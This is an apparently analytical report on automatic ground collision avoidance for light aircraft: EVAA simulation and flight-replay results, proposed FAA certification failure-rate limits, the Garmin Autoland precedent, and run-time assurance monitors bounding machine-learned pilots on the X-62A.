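An alert pilot can wait longer still, because a turn at 60 degrees of bank, which pulls 2 g, has a radius of about 155 m, and the aircraft covers that distance in three seconds. A system that banks only 35 degrees has to take over about 4.5 seconds before this pilot would need to act, which is three times the margin that F-16 test pilots would tolerate.

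LeClair and colleagues consider takeovers with four to ten seconds to spare acceptable for an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot, because that pilot has no plan for the takeover to interrupt. These takeovers would also come later than many warnings. LeClair and colleagues calculate that the standard for warning equipment on light aircraft requires an alert with about nine seconds to spare in a descent of 2,000 feet a minute, and 51 seconds at 250 feet a minute.

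### Protection in simulated emergencies

The Tulsa team tested EVAA on a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, over 2,500 square miles of southern California. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground from a random position, speed, bank angle and heading, in random winds. When EVAA commanded an escape, a second autopilot, built by the team, flew it. The team compared the path with a more detailed map to see whether the aircraft had hit the ground.

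In 64,493 simulations, EVAA took over 49,804 times. The aircraft still crashed in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%. The researchers discarded one crash in which EVAA had not taken over, because the aircraft had started too close to the terrain.

| Escape | Times flown | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.6% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.7% |
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.8% |

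Left turns did worst, probably because EVAA predicts them less accurately. In 645 separate tests of the predictions, the team found the largest problems with left turns, heavy loads and steep starting banks. From a 60-degree bank, the aircraft could end up 600 feet outside the predicted path. Many of the 771 crashes happened in steep mountains or near stalling speed, when an aircraft has no spare speed to convert into height.

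With so many runs, chance could have moved the overall rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is how closely the simulation resembles real flying. The engineers tuned EVAA's predictions to the same simulated Cessna they used to test it. The aircraft was also lightly loaded, with one pilot and no passengers or luggage.

The second autopilot could pull about 3.4 g, more than certified autopilots usually do, but this probably made little difference in a shallow descent. By the pull-out formula used earlier for the F-16, recovering from a 20-degree descent at 90 knots loses about 5 m at 3.4 g and 13 m at 2 g. A more serious problem is that the simulated autopilot could apply the full power a climb needs, while most light aircraft have no automatic throttle. LeClair and colleagues suggest a voice telling the pilot to adjust the power, which would not help an unconscious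 pilot.

Most of the simulated aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50 feet EVAA allows for, so EVAA often acted earlier than it needed to. This was partly because the Cessna tended to climb better than EVAA predicted.

### Replaying 8,241 real flights

The Tulsa team tested how often EVAA would interrupt ordinary flying by running it on recorded flights of Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. The recordings came from ADS-B, the signals in which aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The team estimated missing values, such as the bank angle, from changes in course.

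None of the flights ended in a collision, but EVAA would have taken control 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or twice an hour. It would have done so at least once on 34% of flights. The true share may be higher, because the team counted a recording as two flights if the signal disappeared for more than 30 seconds.

| Takeovers during the flight | Share of flights | Share of all takeovers |
|---|---|---|
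| None | 66% | – |
| One | 19% | 23% |
| Two to four | 11% | 33% |
| Five or more | 4% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the team's counts. Just 4% of flights account for more than two-fifths of the takeovers, and many of those flights were training flights on which pilots circled an airport and repeatedly practised landing.

**Runway suppression.** EVAA ignores the ground inside a rectangle around each runway in its database, since aircraft are supposed to land there. When the team replayed the March flights, turning this function on cut takeovers from 3,482 to 1,819 and the share of flights affected from 60% to 34%. Most of the remaining takeovers happened just outside the rectangles.

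In a touch-and-go, the pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. The aircraft is low and slow as it lines up with the runway, often before it enters the rectangle. Position errors also made some aircraft appear to leave the runway during landing or takeoff. The team warned that a takeover at this stage could itself endanger the aircraft.

On one training flight, the pilot practised an emergency landing away from any recorded runway, and EVAA would have taken over as soon as the aircraft took off again. The team judged several takeovers on this flight to be warranted, presumably because the aircraft was so low. But they were nuisances by the definition in Section 1, because the pilot had chosen to fly that low and was in control.

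On another flight, the recorded altitude twice fell almost to zero within seconds. Such errors affected fewer than 1% of flights. These cases may overstate the problem, because an aircraft's own instruments might have been correct when its broadcast was wrong.

The replay also assumed there was no wind. Pilots usually land into the wind, so an aircraft with an airspeed of 65 knots in a 15-knot headwind would appear to be flying at 50, almost its stalling speed. EVAA would then predict a poor climb and act sooner. The no-wind assumption may therefore have caused some of the takeovers near runways.

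The Tulsa team suggested suppressing takeovers within a set distance of any airstrip. This would probably remove many unwanted takeovers, but it would also leave pilots unprotected if they descended into a dark hillside on the way to the runway. Many private pilots use airstrips missing from the database, where suppression would not help, so the team also called for a method that does not depend on recorded runways.

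At two takeovers an hour, removing 99% of them would still leave one every 50 hours, so the improvement would have to be very large. LeClair and colleagues give the US rate of fatal accidents in general aviation as 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours. If the system could prevent 26% of those accidents, it would prevent one about every 390,000 hours. With two takeovers an hour, only about one takeover in 800,000 would prevent a fatal accident.

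### Blackbird's flight tests

Blackbird installed a different release of EVAA in a research aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. Its team included pilots and engineers who had helped test Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35. They flew 61.3 hours over 53 flights. They re-created CFIT accidents from US investigators' files, and the system avoided the terrain.

LeClair and colleagues report a low rate of nuisance takeovers in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports, but give no count. The test pilots judged some takeovers to be nuisances, and the team found critical deficiencies in the software. All the takeovers passed the nuisance test in the standard for warning equipment, including those that pilots considered nuisances or that came from system errors. That test is very lenient. In a cruise descent of 2,000 feet a minute, an alert fails only if it comes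 more than about 31 seconds before the last chance to pull up.

If EVAA had taken over unnecessarily twice an hour, as in the Tulsa replay, Blackbird's pilots would have had about 120 unnecessary takeovers in 61.3 hours. They would hardly have called that rate low, so the two results cannot measure the same thing. The software releases differed, and Blackbird's aircraft measured its own airspeed and bank angle, which the Tulsa team had to estimate. The flying probably differed too, since test pilots on planned runs are unlikely to have spent as much time circling airports as the students at Van Nuys did.

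The two teams also counted unwanted takeovers differently. The Tulsa team counted nearly every takeover on a flight that ended safely, while Blackbird relied on its pilots' opinions. A test pilot who has deliberately dived at a hill may well welcome a takeover that a student would resent during a normal landing.

Both results can therefore be correct, but Tulsa's is the better guide to how private pilots would experience this software because it comes from their own flying. Replaying the same recordings through Blackbird's release would show how much of the difference between the two results comes from the software.

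### What 61.3 hours can prove

Suppose unwanted takeovers happen at random at a rate of $f$ per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-fT}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$f = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Even if there had been no unwanted takeovers in Blackbird's 61.3 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one every 20 hours. If there had been three, the upper limit would be about one every eight hours. To support stronger claims, testers need far more flying:

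| Claim: no more than one unwanted takeover per | Hours needed without any | Time for five aircraft flying 600 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 60 | About a week |
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 year |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 10 years |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 100 years |

One unwanted takeover during the test raises the second requirement from 3,000 hours to about 4,700. The hours count only for the software version that the testers flew, so if engineers fix a fault, the count restarts from zero unless they can show that the change affects nothing else.

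Testers can save time by flying difficult routes. An hour among ridges gives many more chances for a nuisance takeover than an hour of cruise over a plain, but it does much less to reveal faults unrelated to terrain, such as a sensor that fails after years of use.

Testing protection takes much less effort than testing for unwanted takeovers, because testers can create the threat. About 200 recoveries without a failure would show that the system fails in no more than 1.5% of similar emergencies. The F-16 team's 1,670 recoveries were more than enough for this.

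### What simulation can add

LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight tests and simulator sessions alone could establish how often such a complex system fails. They recommend running large numbers of randomised simulations, the method the Tulsa team used to measure protection. EVAA follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same response, and engineers can repeat and examine any error they find.

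Replaying recorded flights is also fast. The Tulsa team's computer took about a day to process each month of recordings. At that pace, 300,000 hours would take about a year on one machine, or a few days on a hundred. Engineers could replay the same flights after every software change, so a correction would no longer require years of test flying.

However, a simulation can reveal only the kinds of error that its designers include. The Tulsa simulations included differences of up to 150 feet between EVAA's map and a more accurate one, and the aircraft still recovered. But LeClair and colleagues report that nearly all the serious faults engineers first found in military systems came from inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data, so a simulation should also include maps with gaps and false hills. It should also include failing sensors and pilots who fight the autopilot.

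Flight tests can show whether the simulated aircraft behaves like a real one. Blackbird could, for example, compare the path EVAA predicted with the path the aircraft actually flew for each recovery, and if the two often disagreed, a million simulated flights would not make up for it. A few dozen hours of flying are much better suited to that job than to measuring a rare failure rate directly. (How low that rate has to be is a question for certification.)

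### Automatic takeovers already on light aircraft

Hook and colleagues found no automatic ground collision system on sale for light aircraft. The FAA VAIL project is developing open-source versions, which would let other engineers inspect and test the code.

Regulators have already certified other systems that take control of light aircraft. LeClair and colleagues list envelope protection, which acts when an aircraft approaches an unsafe speed or attitude; a command that returns the aircraft to level flight; and Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands it if the pilot cannot. These systems show that an autopilot can take over safely in an emergency, but they can avoid unwanted takeovers more easily than ground collision avoidance can. A private pilot seldom needs to fly at an extreme angle or close to a stall for long, while every flight ends with a deliberate descent to the ground.

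## What failure rates certification could allow

For nearly all aircraft equipment, US regulators require failures with worse effects to be rarer. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, grade each by its likely effect, and show that it will happen no more often than its grade allows. The FAA's advisory circular *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) gives the limits for small aircraft. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to meet a rule, and manufacturers may propose another.

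The failure rate limits depend on the class of aircraft. Class I is mostly single-engine piston aircraft weighing 6,000 pounds or less, and Class IV is mostly commuter aircraft.

| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Class I limit | Class IV limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
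| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to an occupant | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 1 billion hours |

At the Class I limit, a pilot who flies 100 hours a year would have a hazardous failure about once in 1,000 years. A fleet of 50,000 aircraft, each flown 100 hours a year, would have about 50 a year. At the Class IV limit, the same fleet would have one every two years.

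The FAA worked backwards from accident records to set the Class I limits. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident in every 10,000 hours of flight in restricted visibility, and failures of the aircraft's own systems seemed to cause about a tenth of them. The FAA assumed that an aircraft has about ten possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided the risk equally among them:

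$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The limits are stricter for heavier aircraft because they have fewer fatal accidents. Cost is the other reason for having four classes. The FAA believes that owners of the lightest aircraft could not have afforded modern displays and similar safety equipment under a single strict standard. A limit can lead to deaths if it keeps a useful device out of the cockpit, and this is the main argument for relaxing the limits for automatic collision avoidance.

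### Looser limits for traffic alerts

The FAA has already relaxed the limits for one collision avoidance system. On airliners a hazardous failure must normally be rarer than one in 10 million hours. For TCAS II, the limits are those in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), also known as AC 20-151C:

| Failure | Near airports | En route |
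|---|---|---|
| TCAS II is out of order | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| A resolution advisory (RA) is missing, with no sign of a fault | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| A system failure causes a false RA | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| A hardware failure causes an incorrect RA | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |

EASA also limits loss of function to once per 1,000 hours. The FAA classes an incorrect or missing resolution advisory (RA) caused by software as a hazardous failure. Its allowance for missing RAs en route is therefore 100 times the ordinary limit for hazardous failures, and near airports it is 1,000 times that limit.

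The FAA views TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who keeps the main responsibility for avoiding other aircraft. If TCAS II fails silently, the crew are in roughly the same position as they would be without it, and they come to harm only if they meet a threatening aircraft before someone finds the fault. Manufacturers may assume that a potential threat appears once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. The hourly limits on missing RAs differ tenfold, but dividing them by those rates gives similar limits per encounter, with one missing RA allowed in 1,000 near airports and one in 500 en route.

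That reasoning doesn't cover false RAs, which can occur without another aircraft. The FAA probably tolerates them because a pilot flies the manoeuvre and it usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet. The limit also covers only false RAs caused by a system failure. The alerts near Washington in March 2025 came from outside interference, so an aircraft that received them could still meet the limit.

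The circular covers alerts. The FAA leaves the connection between TCAS II and the autopilot to separate guidance.

### The 2024 proposal for ground collision avoidance

LeClair and colleagues proposed extending this exception to automatic ground collision avoidance on Class I aircraft. The FAA sponsored their roadmap, which carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy". They chose Class I, the lightest aircraft, because its rules are the least restrictive and its CFIT rate is high.

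Their argument starts from a difference between this system and ordinary equipment. A normal safety assessment asks how often a failure will make an ordinary flight dangerous. Ground collision avoidance is meant to act when the flight is already dangerous, so LeClair and colleagues would judge it by the risk ratio, which compares collisions with the system and without it. On that basis they propose these grades and limits:

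| Event | Grade | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground; 1 in 10 hours when flying continuously at 500 feet |
| Erroneous activation | Major | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 hours near airports; 1 in 100,000 hours en route |
| Failed recovery | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 hours |

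The limit for failed recoveries and the main limit for nuisances reuse the FAA's figure for TCAS II being out of order. The limits on induced risk reuse the figures for false RAs. For a Class I aircraft, the en-route limit on induced risk is no looser than the ordinary limit for a hazardous failure, but the limit near airports is ten times looser. For these aircraft, the limit on failed recoveries is 1,000 times looser than the ordinary limit for a catastrophic failure.

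LeClair and colleagues classify an erroneous activation of automatic collision avoidance as major because FAA guidance already classifies misleading commands to an autopilot that way. They concede that the true severity lies somewhere between major and hazardous, because the same fault is far more dangerous on some flights than on others. They also argue that regulators already accept something worse. If ice blocks the airspeed sensor on an aircraft with automatic stall protection, the autopilot may push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening.

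The lower grade depends on keeping the ground avoidance software separate from the autopilot. The software only sends manoeuvre commands, which the autopilot flies at its normal rates and within its normal limits. A single fault can therefore produce a command for a wrong turn or climb, but it cannot drive the control surfaces to their stops. Without that separation, LeClair and colleagues would expect regulators to treat the whole installation as an autopilot, in which one fault must not be able to drive the surfaces to their stops on more than one axis.

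Separation doesn't make the command more likely to be right, and an autopilot's gentle turn can still be towards a mountain. Boeing also classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would stop it in time.

LeClair and colleagues define when a flight is already dangerous by how much time the pilot has left to start a recovery. Air Force testers treat a dive with more than eight seconds to spare as routine, one with less than four seconds as medium risk, and one with less than 2.5 seconds as high risk, which they define as more than one chance in 1,000 of hitting the ground. In the roadmap's central example, which builds on this approach, a system takes over at a point from which one aircraft in 1,000 would otherwise crash. The system makes flying safer as long as it fails in fewer than one takeover in 1,000.

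The evidence linking seconds to probabilities is weak. LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that the link is "by no means validated statistically", and it describes alert professionals flying planned dives. They would allow private pilots more time, but the earlier the system takes over, the more pilots would have recovered unaided, and the better the system has to be to improve on them.

Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out, but a software mistake is present from the start and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Regulators so control software through the rigour of its development process, graded from Level A, the strictest, to Level E. LeClair and colleagues propose Level C, which the FAA expects for hazardous failures on Class I aircraft. The FAA requires Level B for the software that generates RAs in TCAS II. The proposal therefore takes its failure rates from an airliner system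 and its software standard from light aircraft, and each is the more lenient of the two options. The defence is again that a stricter level could make the system too expensive for the owners who need it, and that the FAA accepts Level C on Class I aircraft even for catastrophic failures.

An erroneous activation can turn from major to catastrophic if the pilot does nothing. For such faults, industry standards require prominent alerts and written emergency procedures. The proposed system shows a silent visual cue just before it takes over, because a sound at that point would itself become a nuisance. It gives visual and spoken warnings when the autopilot engages. The pilot can disconnect the system at any time, and it switches to standby automatically if its position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor.

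LeClair and colleagues want the visual warning to stay on for as long as the system detects a terrain threat, even after the pilot disconnects. That would help a confused pilot who had disconnected during a real emergency. But if the threat came from a false hill in the database, the warning would stay on even though the pilot had been right to disconnect. In cloud, that pilot might well end up following it.

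### Per hour or per takeover

The choice of unit matters a great deal for the limit on failed recoveries. A recovery can fail only when there is a real threat, and real threats are far rarer than one in 1,000 hours. By the accident estimates in the previous section, automatic ground collision avoidance could prevent about one fatal accident in every 390,000 hours. A system that never saved anybody would therefore have about one failed recovery in 390,000 hours and would easily meet the proposed limit.

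If the limit instead means one failure in 1,000 takeovers against real threats, it is very demanding. The simulated Cessna crashed in about 1.5% of EVAA's takeovers, about 15 times the limit, and the 98% protection that the Air Force estimated for the F-16 would not meet it either.

LeClair and colleagues count failures per flight hour in their table of limits but per takeover in their central example. Flight hours suit the figure they borrowed, which limits how often TCAS II may be out of order, because a device that is off for one hour in 1,000 misses only about a thousandth of the threats. Regulators would need a separate limit per takeover to cover how well a working system recovers the aircraft.

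The central example also works only if it counts every takeover, needed or not. A system that takes over needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the proposed nuisance goal, would make about 390 needless takeovers for each fatal accident it could prevent. If one in 390 of those takeovers ended in a fatal crash, the system would cause as many fatal accidents as it could prevent. Tests against real threats, such as the simulation that produced the 1.5%, do not measure how often needless takeovers would end in crashes.

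### How many induced dangers would end in a crash

The proposed en-route limit on induced risk is one event per 100,000 hours. In the FAA's 2019 baseline, US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours from all causes. If every permitted event were fatal, a system at the limit would roughly double that rate. The FAA's goal for 2028 is 0.89, a reduction of 0.09, which is less than a tenth of the event rate the limit would permit.

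The proposal therefore depends on how few of these events end in a crash. Let $r$ be the rate of induced dangers, $c$ the share of them that end in a fatal crash, $b$ the rate of fatal accidents that the system could prevent, and $s$ the share of those that it does prevent. Then

$$\text{risk ratio} = (1-s) + \frac{c\,r}{b}$$

The table uses $b$ = 0.25 per 100,000 hours and $s$ = 98.45%, the rate in the simulations. The last column assumes that aircraft spend a fifth of their time near airports, where the limit is ten times looser.

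| Share of induced dangers that end in a fatal crash | Risk ratio, all flying en route | Risk ratio, a fifth of flying near airports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 | 11 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

At the proposed limits, the system would be excellent if pilots escaped 99% of the dangers it caused, but worse than having no system if they escaped only 90%. The limits do not specify that percentage.

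Most erroneous activations are probably harmless, but the limit already excludes those, because it counts only activations that create a risk of collision. Preventing a crash then depends mostly on the pilot, who may struggle to recognise a false takeover in cloud. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA stopped relying on quick crew responses to stabiliser failures, and it could reasonably take the same approach to erroneous activations.

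The dangers a system induces would be worst in poor visibility, where flying was already far more dangerous than average. The FAA's historical figure for light aircraft in restricted visibility is one fatal accident in 10,000 hours. If a system could prevent 26% of those accidents, as in the estimate for general aviation as a whole, it would prevent about 2.6 per 100,000 hours of such flying. It would then do more good than harm even if every permitted en-route event were fatal. This argument depends on the old accident figure, and it would not help near airports, where the permitted rate is ten events per 100,000 hours.

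Near airports, LeClair and colleagues resort to suppressing most takeovers, which reduces protection. Their definitions also leave a gap. "Terminal" means within three nautical miles of an airport and below 1,000 feet, and "en route" means more than five miles away and above 1,000 feet. An aircraft flying low through hills 20 miles from any runway fits neither category, although much of the danger lies there. They recognise that someone would have to show separately that failures are rare enough in this kind of flying, and they expect its small share of total hours to help.

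A system's actual failure rate might be far below the certification limit, but that would be hard to prove. The FAA considers a normal certification flight test too small a sample to measure failure probabilities, so engineers mostly demonstrate them by analysis. The result depends on whether they have thought of every way the system can fail.

### Who bears the added risk

The FAA's limits apply to the average failure rate, which is the number of failures expected over the life of all aircraft of a type divided by their total flight hours. This average can be good even when some of the people harmed were never in much danger.

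Suppose a fleet flies a tenth of its hours at night among mountains, with 20 preventable fatal accidents per million hours, and the rest in daylight over plains, with 0.5 per million. A system prevents all of these accidents but causes one fatal accident per million hours in both settings. Across the fleet, fatal accidents fall from 2.45 to 1 per million hours, a risk ratio of about 0.4. The risk falls to a twentieth of its former level for pilots in the mountains but doubles for those over the plains.

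When people face similar risks, it is reasonable for all of them to prefer the lower average risk, because nobody knows in advance whose life a safety device will save. But pilots who fly over plains know they are less likely to need the device than pilots who fly among mountains at night. Owners of light aircraft can decline to buy the system, but their passengers seldom get to choose.

Engineers can also reduce the unfairness directly. Over flat country the system rarely needs to act, and a false takeover high above a plain leaves the aircraft with nothing to hit. The induced risk should therefore fall in roughly the same places as the benefit, unless the fault can occur anywhere, as a false position can. Regulators could check this by requiring a risk ratio below one for each main kind of flying, as well as for the fleet.

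LeClair and colleagues share the concern behind this objection, and their en-route limit for induced dangers is 100 times lower than their limit for failed recoveries. But because real threats are rare, these limits would still permit about four induced dangers for every fatal accident the system could prevent. They also warn that a flawed safety system could erode public trust in the industry and its regulators. A single well-publicised crash could do that, even if the system's average safety record was good.

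### Emergency autoland as a precedent

LeClair and colleagues assume that regulators will relax their usual demands for backup components, as they did for emergency autoland. The FAA first certified Garmin's version in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, and only one activation in real flying had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

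Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, broadcasts radio messages, flies to the airport, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

The one real activation of Garmin Autoland happened on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency systems took over the aircraft. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated, but they left Autoland on and let it land the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

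The operator's chief executive told AIN that the crew left the emergency systems in control because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know what had caused the pressure loss. The systems were also "all-or-nothing", so the pilots could not keep some automated functions and take over the rest. They were ready to fly by hand if anything went wrong.

The pilots welcomed the help, so this was not a nuisance activation by the definitions used for collision avoidance. But Autoland kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency, which was untrue, and the controller closed the airport to other traffic. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA opened an investigation. Starting Autoland without checking on the pilots is sensible, because people without oxygen at that height may have only minutes of useful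 consciousness, but the radio message could be more careful.

The Autoland precedent shows that regulators will let a machine take control of a light aircraft from a pilot who may be conscious. It is weaker evidence of how often they would allow a takeover to be wrong. Autoland's triggers are simple, and none requires the computer to predict a collision. If the 2,500 aircraft have flown an average of 200 hours each with the system, it has activated once in 500,000 hours. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 100,000 hours, a hundredth of the nuisance rate that LeClair and colleagues propose for cruise.

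Pilots also have much longer to correct a mistaken Autoland activation than a mistaken avoidance maneuver. The King Air's crew had many minutes to watch the system and decide whether to disconnect it. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly banks to avoid a supposed hill may have only a few seconds.

### Regulators and airliner makers in 2026

*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports new autoland certifications for business jets during 2026. In September the FAA and EASA approved an emergency autoland system on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

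Automatic ground collision avoidance for light aircraft has no equivalent approval. LeClair and colleagues drafted their limits as an addition to the FAA's small-aircraft circular and hoped the roadmap would lead to a dedicated one, but the FAA does not appear to have published either. A manufacturer could still agree on limits with the FAA, though they would apply only to its own product. Since 2017 the rules for small aircraft have specified the safety outcome and let each applicant propose how to demonstrate it.

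In a safety framework for aircraft automation, the FAA cautions that automation can increase a pilot's workload in demanding situations, including managing a failure, and that pilots' skill depends on how often they perform a task. Both points matter for the proposal because it relies on pilots to recognise a false takeover that most of them would never have experienced.

The FAA has been tightening its general rules for airliners. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of airliner systems, including flight controls. According to FLYING Magazine, the FAA has also issued guidance on ACAS X, which succeeds TCAS II and should produce fewer false alerts.

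Airbus lets the autopilot fly RAs, but no airliner maker appears to offer a system that flies the aircraft away from terrain. One obstacle is a US operating rule that bars airlines from using an autopilot below 500 feet en route. Unlike the takeoff rule, it has no exception for aircraft whose manuals permit a lower height. An automatic escape from a hillside would often have to begin or continue below 500 feet. LeClair and colleagues suggest a single exception for emergency functions, which would remove the conflict without changing how airlines use the autopilot on ordinary flights.

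## Collision avoidance as a limit on a machine-learned pilot

Auto GCAS protects an F-16 when its pilot has passed out or lost track of the ground. The same kind of system can protect an aircraft from software that flies it badly. Since December 2022 the US Air Force has let machine-learned software fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards, with human pilots aboard to take over. Such software learns its behaviour in training rather than following rules that an engineer wrote and can check, so the test teams rely on limits imposed from outside it.

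### What bounded the software

The Air Force's test pilot school has used the X-62A for more than two decades, mostly to imitate how other aircraft handle. In 2022 engineers added the computing power to run machine-learned pilots, which their developers call agents. AFRL describes 12 flights that December in which agents fought simulated opponents. Four teams supplied agents to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA, 2023). One of them, Shield AI, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and ran millions of simulated dogfights a day. In September 2023 agents flew the X-62A in real dogfights against a crewed F-16.

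The Air Current reports that the X-62A's main protection, a system from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting" because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble for a moment. Unlike Auto GCAS, a safety trip does not return control to the pilot it interrupted.

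Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation between aircraft of 1,000 feet. These were "knock-it-off" criteria, meaning that breaching either was a reason to call off the fight. Shield AI does not say whether the aircraft enforced them automatically. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the first simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the developers added one before live flights. These accounts do not say whether Auto GCAS was switched on.

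Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots never used their disengage switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews never had to take control in the flights leading up to them. Even so, 21 flights without a crew takeover are compatible with a true rate of one takeover in seven flights. None of the accounts gives the number of safety trips, so they don't show how often the automatic limits stopped an agent.

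### Later projects

In 2025, students at the USAF Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works to build agents that dodge missiles, in a project called Have Remy. The X-62A flew real manoeuvres against simulated missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project's purpose to that of Auto GCAS.

Aerospace America describes roughly six flights. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". They took over again once the agent had escaped the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters, though there is no figure for how often it exceeded them. On one run, the agent tried to go left by banking right and pushing instead of banking left and pulling, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive.

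Have Remy also added a different kind of monitor. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that, over more than 100 test points, algorithms compared how the agents flew with how they had behaved in simulation. This comparison could show that an agent is outside its experience well before the aircraft nears a limit.

According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school tested new safety rules in April 2026 for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that the user sets. An agent intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

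### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it when it is about to cross a safety limit. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the complex controller is the pilot and the monitor is the software that predicts the recovery manoeuvre. A switch passes the controls to the autopilot, which flies the manoeuvre. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the manoeuvre, but not the pilot, so in principle a neural network could take the pilot's place.

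How safe the result is still depends on the pilot. Let $u$ be the rate at which the pilot would hit the ground without the system, $m$ the share of those crashes that the system fails to prevent, and $i$ the rate of crashes it induces. Then

$$\text{crash rate} = u\,m + i$$

If the system misses 2% of crashes and causes none, a human who would otherwise crash once in 100,000 hours crashes once in five million. Software that would otherwise crash once in 100 hours crashes once in 5,000, which is still 20 times as often as the human without the system.

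The 2% may not apply to a machine-learned pilot either, because it comes from replays of human pilots' accidents. Software may get into trouble differently, as the outside turn in the Have Remy flight suggests. After an escape, an agent might also dive at the same hill again, which a human pilot who has regained consciousness usually will not do. The X-62A avoids that problem by handing control to a human, but an uncrewed aircraft would need something else to hand control to.

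### Switching late or pushing back gradually

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function limits the pilot more gradually. Engineers define a safety margin $h$, such as the height above a floor, which is positive while the aircraft is safe. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

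With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 m above the floor may descend at up to 100 m/s, but an aircraft 100 m above it may descend at only 10 m/s. An aircraft at the floor may not descend. If the pilot's command would break the rule, the computer substitutes the nearest command that obeys it.

In a steady dive the rule starts to interfere $1/\alpha$ seconds before the aircraft would reach the floor. A larger $\alpha$ delays the interference but requires a harder pull. In the 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second used earlier for the F-16, the largest $\alpha$ a 5-g aircraft can follow is about 0.28. The rule then acts at about 445 m, although a full pull-out works from 210 m and pilots regard any intervention above 400 m as a nuisance. The pull also weakens as the aircraft nears the floor, so the recovery starts earlier and is gentler than it could be.

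Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, set out to fix this. Pulling on the stick does not change the height directly. It changes how quickly the descent slows, so their rule for the ground includes the vertical acceleration:

$$\frac{d^2h}{dt^2} + k_2\frac{dh}{dt} + k_1 h \ge 0$$

The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ decide when the rule takes effect. In a steady dive it does so $k_2/k_1$ seconds before the aircraft would reach the floor. Gains that suit the 30-degree dive put that at about 2.56 seconds, but the same gains fail in other dives at the same speed:

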